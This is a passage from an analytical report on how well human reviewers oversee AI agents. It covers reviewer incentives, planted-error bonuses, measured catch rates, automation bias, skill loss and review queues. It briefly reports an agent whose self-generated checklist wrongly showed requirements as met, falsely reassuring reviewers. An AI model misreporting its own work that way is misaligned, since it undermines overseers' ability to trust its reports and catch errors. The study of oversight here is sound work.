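The obvious way to get reviewers to read carefully is to pay them for correct decisions. In the claims office, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 98% of the time, because the agent is. One who reads carefully and catches 70% of the errors is right 99.4% of the time. Suppose careful reading takes effort that the reviewer values at $2 a claim. For the extra 1.4 percentage points to make up for that effort, the office must pay a bonus of about $143 for each correct decision, and it pays that bonus on nearly every claim. If the agent's error rate falls to 1%, the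 bonus doubles to $286, and at 0.1% it is $2,857. No firm would pay this, because even at the 2% rate the review avoids only $2.66 of losses per claim.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose argument about the pay needed for vigilance came up earlier, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat their result as a special case of a more general theorem. The reviewer chooses an effort level e. More effort catches a larger share of errors, d(e), but costs the reviewer more, g(e). The firm sees only whether the final outputs are right. With a bonus B for each correct output, the reviewer chooses e to maximize

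B·(1 − p + p·d(e)) − g(e)

An extra bit of effort raises the reviewer's expected pay by B·p·d′(e) and costs the reviewer g′(e), where the prime marks the change per unit of effort. The reviewer stops where the two are equal, so to get effort e the firm must set B at g′(e)/(p·d′(e)). Yin and colleagues prove that if the reviewer is indifferent to risk and pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C depends on how much effort the firm wants. This still holds if the firm checks only a random sample of ordinary outputs, because most of them are correct whether or not the reviewer is careful. The model also assumes that pay can't be negative. If the firm could fine reviewers heavily for each missed error, it could pay fewer bonuses.

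They then allow risk-averse reviewers and any pay rule under which more correct outputs never reduce pay, including bonuses for high overall accuracy. The required pay still rises without limit as p approaches zero. For a risk-neutral reviewer, however, the lower bound is now C·log(1/p), which grows far more slowly than the bound for linear pay. When the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the bound for linear pay rises tenfold, while this one rises by 50%.

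The general theorem is also less restrictive than it sounds, because its proof requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every error rate. A firm that knows the current rate can sustain effort for less. Suppose the office pays a bonus for every batch of 50 claims without a wrong decision. At a 2% error rate, a careful reviewer produces a clean batch 74% of the time, and one who approves everything unread does so 36% of the time. A bonus of about $266 is then enough to sustain effort, at an average cost of just under $4 a claim instead of about $142. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, a bonus for clean batches of 1,000 claims costs about the same per claim.

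However, somebody has to find out whether the batch is clean. Reading all 50 claims again costs as much as the first review, and if the firm waits for complaints, the errors will already have taken effect. Even a careful reviewer would miss errors in one batch in four and lose the bonus on it. The paradox is therefore strongest where the firm learns about errors late or not at all.

The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's partly AI-generated summary of Bastani and Cachon's research describes what firms may do instead of paying reviewers to stay vigilant. They may let the AI run alone, delay adopting it, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that reviewers know where to look for errors.

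### Planted errors with a bonus

Yin and colleagues propose paying for something that careful reading changes more. The firm replaces a small share ρ (rho) of the agent's outputs with wrong ones whose correct version it already knows. A reviewer who corrects a planted error earns a bonus b. The reviewer can't tell planted errors from ordinary work, so the only way to earn the bonus is to read everything with some care. The best effort now satisfies

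ρ·μ(b)·d′(e) = g′(e)

where μ(b) is the value that the reviewer places on the bonus. The agent's error rate does not appear in the condition, so the firm can keep the same bonus as the agent improves.

If one item in twenty is a planted error, the claims office needs to pay a bonus of about $57 for each one caught. A reviewer who catches 70% of them earns $2 per item on average, which covers the effort of checking, and one who approves everything unread earns nothing. The bonus stays at $57 even when the agent's error rate is 0.1%, whereas the simple accuracy bonus would have to be $2,857 for each correct decision. Mitchell and colleagues' "canaries", which measure the catch rate, could also serve as the planted errors for this bonus.

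Planting errors gives reviewers a reason to read carefully, but it does not by itself make review worthwhile. Careful reading still costs about $2 a claim, and the losses it avoids shrink as the agent improves. Below the break-even error rate, careful review costs more than it saves. At a 2% error rate, review gains the office $0.56 per claim ($2.66 of avoided losses, less $2 for reading and $0.10 for false rejections). Reviewers also read one planted error for every 19 real claims, which costs about $0.11 per real claim and leaves a gain of $0.45. Over 19 claims that comes to about $9, so if preparing a planted error costs more than that, the gain disappears.

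The scheme also stops working if reviewers can identify every planted error before reading closely, because they then have no reason to read anything else. Yin and colleagues show that effort on an ordinary output depends on how likely the reviewer thinks it is to contain a planted error, so a suspicion is enough to keep some effort going. The safest source of planted errors is the agent's own past mistakes, because they look exactly like real errors. The firm needs a stock of them, though, and a good agent makes few. Altering correct outputs gives an unlimited supply, but the alterations have to resemble mistakes that the agent would make. Amounts of money are hard to alter well, since a reviewer may reasonably accept a payment that is a few dollars off and will notice at once if it is off by thousands.

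When a reviewer in a claims office misses a planted error, the office must also stop it from reaching the insurer's system, without letting the reviewer see that the item was held back.

Yin and colleagues tested their mechanism only in simulations, using real survey and protein data but simulated workers to label it. The mechanism still beat ordinary accuracy pay when these workers put in only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort, or thought planted errors 20% less likely than they were. Yin and colleagues did not test whether real reviewers would respond to a one-in-twenty chance of a bonus, and they assumed that the firm knows how effort translates into errors caught.

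### Workers who choose whether to check at all

A worker with an AI system can often still do the task by hand. In the model by Huang and colleagues, the worker chooses between working by hand, delegating to the AI and checking its work, and delegating without checking. The paper's illustrative values show how the interests of worker and employer differ. The worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. Success adds 8 to the worker's payoff and failure subtracts 6. For the employer the figures are 14 and 12, and the employer's payoff also falls by 30% of the worker's effort. The table gives the result for a worker whose effort in doing the task by hand subtracts 1.5 from the worker's payoff.

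| What the worker does | Chance of success | Net value to worker | Net value to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 75% | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Delegates and does not check | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, as a skilled checker | 81% | 4.2 | 8.7 |

A worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors gains little from checking, so the choice is effectively between the first two rows. Delegating without checking leaves this worker better off by 0.1 and the employer worse off by more than 2. Even a worker who judges the AI accurately will make this choice if the effort saved matters more to them than the lost quality. A skilled checker with the same tool also delegates but finds about 60% of the AI's errors, which leaves both the worker and the employer better off.

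The switch is sudden because the value of delegating is proportional to how much the worker delegates, so if delegating one task is worthwhile, delegating all of them is. If working by hand cost 1.3 instead of 1.5, the poor checker would do every task by hand. Huang and colleagues find that the switch is gradual if each further step of delegation costs the worker more than the last, but that employers still lose from some workers' choices.

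A better AI can leave the employer worse off. Suppose a worker is poor at checking, and the effort of working by hand is 1.0 for them. When the AI is 65% accurate, this worker does the task by hand, which is worth 7.2 to the employer. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker delegates without checking, which is worth 6.2. The AI is still less accurate than the worker, but it is now good enough that the worker prefers to use it. According to the paper's extension to mistaken beliefs, overrating the AI has a similar effect because a wider range of workers delegate when they shouldn't.

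Employers can respond by giving workers a larger share of the gain from success, but Huang and colleagues find that the effect of the same transfer varies widely between workers. Rewarding the checking itself is more dependable in their model, since it increases the number of workers who check and reduces the number whose delegation hurts the employer. The employer has to be able to observe the checking, and planted errors partly make that possible. Training also helps, and the cheapest way to bring a worker up to the employer's standard is often to improve their checking rather than their speed at the task.

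Huang and colleagues show how a firm could estimate the model's quantities from its own data, using records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when using the AI. The AI by itself matched them in 36.8%. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI. When fitted to these figures, the model implies that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. The clinician's two scores differ by only two cases, so the example cannot confirm that AI made this clinician less accurate, and Huang and colleagues do not present it as a test of the model's claims.

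## How often people catch an AI system's errors

The claims office example uses invented rates of 70% for catching wrong decisions and 1% for stopping correct ones. In the few experiments where people checked an AI agent's finished work, they caught between 39% and 65% of its errors, depending on the task and on what they could see of the agent's steps. The experiments were small, and errors were far more common in them than they would be in most offices.

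### Checking answers from an agent that browses the web

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of people overseeing Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In two of them, participants read the agent's final answers to questions that nobody could answer from a single screenshot, and judged whether each answer was right. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked at a large technology firm and were familiar with agents.

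One study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The other study compared the agent's full log with the same log plus a linked checklist. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| What the reviewer saw | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers not accepted | Average time per answer |
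|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |
| Full log | 13 of 24 (54%) | 2 of 24 | 3.9 minutes |
| Full log with linked checklist | 13 of 24 (54%) | 0 of 24 | 3.7 minutes |

Altogether, participants caught 62 of 117 wrong answers (53%) and did not accept 5 of 84 correct ones (6%). If the claims office's reviewers did no better, its break-even error rate would rise from 1.6% to about 2.6%, or to about 4.5% if each check took four minutes instead of two. The office would then lose money reviewing its ordinary claims, where the agent errs 2% of the time. It would still gain about $48 on each large commercial claim, where the agent errs 5% of the time and an error costs $2,000.

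The checklist did best among the three summaries, but each summary came with its own questions, so the checklist's may have been easier. When the researchers balanced the questions, adding a checklist to the log did not help participants catch more errors. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. Participants who missed an error were also more confident with the checklist (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than without it (3.6). The checklist was based on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick wherever the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

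### Hidden defects in code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code was correct, some failed an automatic check, and some passed the check but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects that the check missed, or 39%.

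In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

Participants did some checking beyond the automatic check in 65 of the 71 cases. In 23 cases they made only a general check, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of these they misread the evidence, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A firm that measures its catch rate should therefore count an error as caught only if reviewers also get it corrected, because otherwise it remains in the work.

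The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Because the rates vary this much, a firm can't assume that a catch rate from someone else's experiment applies to its own reviewers. Reviewers' own impressions are unreliable too, since participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place.

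### Rare errors and automation bias

Mitchell and colleagues review research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and on the complacency that develops when people rely on automation. Dissanayake and colleagues saw signs of complacency within a single session. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct piece of code came in between. This is weak evidence that a single success is enough to make people relax, because the second figure comes from only six people and the order of the tasks made no difference overall.

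If success does make people relax, the experiments probably overstate how many errors an office would catch, because errors were much more common in them. In the Magentic-UI studies, half or more of the answers participants judged were wrong, and two-thirds of the coding tasks began with defective code, compared with one claim in 50 at the claims office. In the face-recognition tests, reviewers caught a smaller share of the false matches when there were fewer of them and they were harder to see. Low stakes, however, lead experiments to understate how many errors people would catch at work. One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more carefully if something serious depended on the result.

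Field data cover far more cases but usually show only whether people agreed with the AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who read over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all.

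The fall could mean that radiologists learned to stop overruling correct flags, or that they stopped noticing wrong ones. Patient mortality did not change, but it is a coarse measure of whether reviewers catch errors. The share of outputs that a reviewer stops is

p·d + (1 − p)·f

which is 2.38% in the claims office. Suppose it falls to about 1.7%. If the reviewers now catch only 35% of wrong decisions, review loses about $0.77 a claim. If they still catch 70% but stop only 0.3% of correct decisions, review gains about $0.63. A manager who tracks only the rejection rate can't tell these situations apart.

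### Comparing a reviewed agent with the agent alone

The best-known evidence against pairing people with AI is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

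The second comparison helps someone choosing freely between a person, an AI system and both together. A firm that already uses an agent and is deciding whether to review its work needs to compare the reviewed agent with the agent alone. In one bird-identification task, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. If people alone had been right 95% of the time, the meta-analysis would have counted the 90% as a loss, even though adding people raised the AI's accuracy by 17 points. So the negative average does not show that review adds nothing.

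The results give a reason for caution when the AI is better than the person. In those experiments, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations relative to the AI alone, which is the comparison the firm needs. In detecting fake hotel reviews, for example, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat the people by 0.46 standard deviations, so it beat the AI by even more.

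These experiments measured things like accuracy, which usually counts every mistake equally. But some mistakes cost a firm more than others, so review can pay for itself while making the output less accurate. Suppose the claims office's reviewers stop 3% of correct decisions instead of 1%. The number of mistakes in 10,000 claims rises from the agent's 200 to 354, because the reviewers miss 60 wrong decisions and stop 294 correct ones. The office still gains about $0.37 a claim from review, because a missed error costs $200 and a wrongly stopped claim costs $10.

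The 2024 analysis mostly covers non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. On tasks where participants choose between set options, as a claims reviewer does, the AI alone outperformed people alone. If that is also true of claims, a reviewer who decides each case afresh could make the agent's decisions worse.

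### Radiologists and shared evidence

The radiology experiment mentioned earlier, in which AI predictions brought no average improvement, helps explain why people can fail to benefit from working with a better AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers judged accuracy by agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

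The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' diagnoses when it was highly confident but made them worse when it was uncertain. The radiologists treated its predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves, which can make the AI's help harmful. They also gave the AI too little weight, but Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that this alone can't cause harm.

Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the probability to 80% (odds of 4 to 1). The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 80%. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as separate evidence multiplies the odds to 16 to 1 and becomes 94% sure, although the shared shadow supports only 80%. A claims reviewer who reads the same documents as the agent can make the same mistake by treating the agent's agreement as independent confirmation.

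Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' diagnoses. This suggests that a reviewer adds most when they know something the agent doesn't, such as what a claimant said on the phone. Given how radiologists used the AI's predictions, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

### Stepping in while the agent works

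A person who can intervene during a task can add missing information, change the plan or take over a step that the agent can't manage, instead of only accepting or rejecting the result. In the remaining Magentic-UI study, participants ran three tasks at once and could edit the agent's plans and control its browser. Even so, one of nine completed pizza orders was wrong, as were five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

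In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent asked and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A reviewer who saw only the final figure would have had little reason to question it.

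These figures don't show how many errors the agent would have made alone, so they are not catch rates. Counting how often people step in during successful tasks shows that the agent needed help, but it leaves out the tasks that failed because nobody noticed a problem. To measure what intervention adds, a firm would have to run similar tasks with and without it and compare the results.

Stepping in early can also reduce the work needed to fix an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces where errors began in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error entered about 18% of the way through, long before its effects became visible. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. A person who noticed that evidence could have stopped the agent before it built more work on the mistake. But an AI model labelled these runs after reading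 the whole log and knowing that each had failed, so the 72% doesn't measure how often a busy person would have spotted the evidence.

### How reviewers lose their skill

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. For the same reason, a catch rate measured among reviewers this year may not hold next year.

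Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, highlights a study of how often doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies performed without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the doctors had worked with AI assistance, although each had performed more than 2,000 procedures. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall. Other researchers have disputed that AI was the cause, and the journal has published a correction.

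Bauer also models how much practice people need to keep their skill. In the model, h is the share of cases that a person works through instead of merely approving, and π is the AI's failure rate. People learn from the failures they meet at a rate φ and lose skill at a rate γ. To keep skill constant, h must be at least

h = γ / (φ·π + γ)

The same condition can be written as h·φ·π = γ·(1 − h). The left side is what people learn from the AI's failures in the cases they work through, and the right side is what they forget by only approving the rest. As failures become rarer, people have to work through more cases to learn the same amount. Bauer calculates that radiologists need to work through 92% of cases if the AI fails on 10% of them, and software developers 75% if it fails on 30%.

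Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, based these figures on published evidence and did not estimate the learning and forgetting rates directly. If the two rates were equal, staff at the claims office would have to work through 98% of claims, so the agent would save them very little time. But this result assumes that people learn only when the AI fails. Someone who decides an ordinary claim from the documents presumably learns from that too. If people learn equally from every such case, π drops out of the formula, and staff no longer need more practice as the agent improves.

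Reviewers at the claims office who only approve the agent's decisions could lose the skill that makes their review worthwhile. The colonoscopy detection rate fell by about a fifth, though it counts examinations and not errors. If the office's catch rate fell by the same proportion, it would drop from 70% to 55%, the point at which review stops paying for itself. Prasanna Tambe, a co-director of Wharton Human AI Research, has suggested that firms periodically take AI away from their staff to keep skills sharp. The drawback for the claims office would be the extra time employees spend deciding claims by hand during those periods.

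### What helps people find errors

Showing reviewers organised evidence may help, but the measured gains are small or uncertain. In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), ten experienced researchers and developers judged coding cases from source fragments or from a ledger that linked the same facts. They got 18 of 20 answers right with the fragments and all 20 with the ledger. That difference could easily be chance, and scores this high leave little room for improvement. The meta-analyses disagree about whether explanations from the AI help. The 2024 one found no significant difference, while the 2026 one found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. Neither result shows that reviewers will catch more errors, since an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as the Magentic-UI checklist seems to have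 done.

The coding experiment suggests that reviewers benefit from knowing what to test. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 40 cases where they checked a specific risk in the task's requirements. When they checked only in general terms, they almost never did. A claims office could apply this by asking reviewers to recalculate the payment or confirm the policy's start date, instead of asking whether the decision looks right. But the instructions have to cover the mistakes the agent actually makes. In five cases, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect.

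Feedback may help too. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions to three tasks had done, the share of hidden defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often, but their checks were more relevant and they understood the results better. Some of the gain probably came from practice, since they had also become familiar with the kind of task. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. An office can get this effect only if it tells reviewers which errors they missed.

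Reviewers can also record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Deciding first removes that influence, but the reviewer has to work through the claim from scratch, which may take many times longer than a two-minute check. For ordinary claims, the office could do this only on a sample. The sample would also give reviewers practice at deciding claims without help and show the office how often reviewers and the agent disagree.

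## Delay and limited review capacity

The $2 that the claims office pays for each review covers the reviewer's time but not anything the office loses while a claim waits, which is zero in the basic case. An agent can decide many claims at once, in seconds, but a reviewer reads them one at a time. If reviewers check every claim, the office can't process claims faster than they can review them.

### The ceiling on the speed-up

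Suppose a task takes a person H minutes by hand, while an agent takes M minutes to draft it and the person takes V minutes to review the draft. Even if every draft is right, the speed-up can't exceed H/(M + V), or H/V if the agent is instantaneous. Lijo treats this as a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job a faster machine can't speed up limits the speed-up of the whole.

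The speed-ups of 1.12 to 1.39 quoted earlier come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which measured or estimated the time for each step. Across 220 tasks, experts estimated that they needed 404 minutes per task on average, and other experts validated the estimates. Reviewing a model's draft took 109 minutes, measured as the time a grader spent on their first assessment of a task. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per draft, so without review it was about 90 times faster than the expert. Graders preferred its draft to the expert's work 39% of the time.

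Suppose the expert reviews one draft and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

which is 1.12 times faster than working without the model. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until one passes, it takes 1/0.39 or about 2.6 drafts on average. At 113.5 minutes each, that comes to 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39. If every draft passed, the task would take 113.5 minutes, a speed-up of 3.56.

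These results are from 2025, and newer models probably produce acceptable drafts more often. The table keeps the times fixed and changes only the share of drafts that pass.

| Share of drafts that pass | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.12 | 1.39 |
| 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1, counting ties) | 1.24 | 1.69 |
| 70% | 1.72 | 2.49 |
| 90% | 2.63 | 3.20 |
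| 100% | 3.56 | 3.56 |

Opus 4.1 was the best model in the 2025 paper, and its row assumes that it drafts as fast as GPT-5. Better models save a lot of time until nearly every draft passes, and after that only faster review saves more. Using a model's drafts saves time only if more than about 28% of them pass (113.5/404). With GPT-4o, only 12.5% passed, so the expert took longer than working by hand, and repeated tries more than doubled the time.

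As Lijo points out, the calculation assumes that the expert recognises every bad draft. GDPval's graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. A reviewer who passes a bad draft avoids the 404 minutes of redoing it, so careless review would make the workflow look faster. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Other experts rated about 3% of the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to human work as catastrophic.

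Other assumptions make the agent look slower than it would be. Experts most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts "acceptable but subpar", so many would need some editing rather than a full redo. The comparison also leaves out any review of the expert's own work. If a supervisor would spend 109 minutes reviewing the work whether the expert or the model did it, the task takes 513 minutes without the model, and the ceiling rises to about 4.5.

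### How waiting time grows

The ceiling limits how much labour an agent can save on each task. Delay also depends on how busy the reviewers are. The claims office's reviewer averages two minutes per claim, or 30 claims an hour. Assume that claims arrive at random moments, review times follow an exponential distribution, which varies widely around the average, and the reviewer takes claims in the order they arrive. Let λ (lambda) be the number of claims arriving per minute, s the average review time, and W the average time from a claim's arrival to the end of its review.

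A new claim finds λ·W others ahead of it on average, including any that the reviewer is reading. Each of them needs s more minutes on average, and then the new claim needs its own review:

W = s·(λ·W + 1), so W = s/(1 − λ·s)

At 24 claims an hour, λ is 0.4 and W is 2/(1 − 0.8), or 10 minutes. If each hour a claim spends waiting and in review costs the office $1, also an invented figure, the delay cost w is about $0.17 per claim. Adding w to the numerator of the break-even formula raises the numerator from $2.10 to $2.27 and the break-even error rate from 1.6% to 1.7%.

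| Claims arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time waiting and in review | Delay cost per claim | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | $0.17 | 1.7% |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | $0.33 | 1.8% |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | $1.00 | 2.3% |

When the agent errs 2% of the time, review gains the office $0.56 per claim before the cost of delay. At about 28 claims an hour, delay costs that much, and at 29 the office loses money by reviewing. For every wrong decision, 49 correct ones also wait for review. At 30 claims an hour or more, the queue keeps growing.

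The exact times depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly two minutes, the wait before review would halve, and a claim at the busiest rate would take 31 minutes instead of an hour. Waits are longer when claims arrive in bursts. If an agent works overnight and leaves 240 decisions at nine in the morning, the reviewer has eight hours of work, and the average claim waits about four hours. A reviewer with little spare capacity is also slow to clear a backlog. If they are away for an hour when 27 claims an hour are coming in, they need about nine hours to catch up, because they can review only three more claims an hour than arrive.

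Idle reviewer time also costs money. A second reviewer at 29 claims an hour would cut the average time per claim from an hour to under three minutes, but each reviewer would be idle about half the time. Unless the office has other work for them, it would pay $4.14 in wages per claim to avoid only $2.66 of losses. Even a single reviewer at 24 claims an hour costs $2.50 per claim if the office pays for idle minutes, which leaves a gain of $0.06 before any delay cost. Larger offices have an advantage because reviewers can share a queue. With two reviewers and 58 claims an hour, a claim gets through one shared queue in about 30 minutes on average, half the time it would take with two separate queues.

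Waiting also changes how long a check should be, because an extra minute on one claim delays every claim behind it. The 82-second check, which was best for ordinary claims when delay had no cost, lets a reviewer handle about 44 claims an hour. At 29 arrivals an hour, switching to it from the two-minute check cuts the average time from a claim's arrival to the end of its check from an hour to four minutes. The shorter check catches 56% of wrong decisions instead of 70%, so 88 wrong decisions per 10,000 claims get through instead of 60.

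For some work, w is close to zero. If the insurer pays claims in a weekly batch, an hour's wait usually costs nothing.

### A software company whose output doubled

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of pull requests each of them merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and merged pull requests per engineer rose by slightly more. Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the researchers can't be sure how much of the increase it caused. Their main estimate, which removes changes common to the whole company, is a 1.46-fold increase per developer.

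The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, and delays followed. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer took more than about 63 hours to finish. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still around 73 hours in 2026.

Across all merged pull requests, however, the slowest tenth sped up again in 2026, because more of them skipped human review. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. The researchers write that the company kept pace "by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing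 faster".

There was little sign of the trouble one would expect if the lost human review had been catching many serious errors. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. At face value, this suggests that much of the review took time without improving reliability.

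The evidence is too coarse to settle the question. Counts of reverted changes include only the errors that somebody noticed and chose to reverse. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, against 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repair old faults or new ones written by AI. The company also replaced much of the human review with machine review, so its experience is weak evidence about having no review at all.

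### Whether review explains the gap between code and releases

A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), also found that AI tools increased code output more than finished software. It compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting autocomplete, then agents that work alongside the developer, then agents that work alone raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by a cumulative 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users install) rose by 30%.

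The paper explains this with a model in which AI output counts only if a person has reviewed it. The useful input at each stage is

min(a, φ·h)

where a is the amount the AI produces, h is the human effort spent reviewing it and φ (phi) is how much output one unit of that effort can cover. Once a exceeds φ·h, producing more adds nothing. Each stage then combines what came from the stage before with human effort of its own. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the two substitute for each other poorly, with an elasticity of 0.25, where 1 would be the middle case and 0 would mean no substitution at all.

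With an elasticity σ (sigma) below 1, even unlimited code raises output at the next stage only by a factor of

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ (theta) is the percentage by which that stage's output rises when its input rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, an illustrative value, unlimited code raises the next stage's output by 26%. If it is 0.9, the increase is 115%. As in GDPval's arithmetic, the human part of the work sets a limit that a better agent can't move.

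However, the model infers the human bottleneck from the shrinking gains. It does not time any reviewers, and a shortage of anything else that developers supply, such as design decisions, would produce the same pattern. One way to test the review explanation is to look at where the gains shrink. For agents that work alongside the developer, the increases were:

| Stage | Increase after adoption |
|---|---|
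| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 65% |
| Releases | 20% |

Most of the shrinkage happens before a developer opens a pull request, which is when a colleague would normally start reviewing the code. Some of it may come from the developer's own checking, which is still human review. Some may only reflect wordier code, a possibility the paper raises. Between the pull request and the product's release, colleagues' review can cause delay, but so can testing and deciding what the next version should contain.

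Other studies of open-source projects give little sign that agents' work creates a review backlog. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from every agent it examined were merged faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests had a lower median time to merge than human ones in every month it covers. By contrast, He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests at their company took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, whereas the open-source results may be partly due to people giving agents easier tasks.

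Some of this speed may also come from skipping review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* finds that merging without review is a minority practice, with a rate near zero in the median project, so estimates depend heavily on which projects researchers sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, finds that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, or to 40% when the analysis follows the same active projects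 throughout.

Use of new software is also a bottleneck, and reviewers can't relieve it. Demirer and colleagues found that four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, have had more new apps since mid-2025, but people's use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. Either the additional apps are worse, or users take time to find and adopt them. Review capacity clearly fell behind at the company He and colleagues studied. In the GitHub data it is probably one limit among several, so a firm shouldn't attribute the whole gap between 180% and 30% to human review.

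### Faster checks and more reviewers

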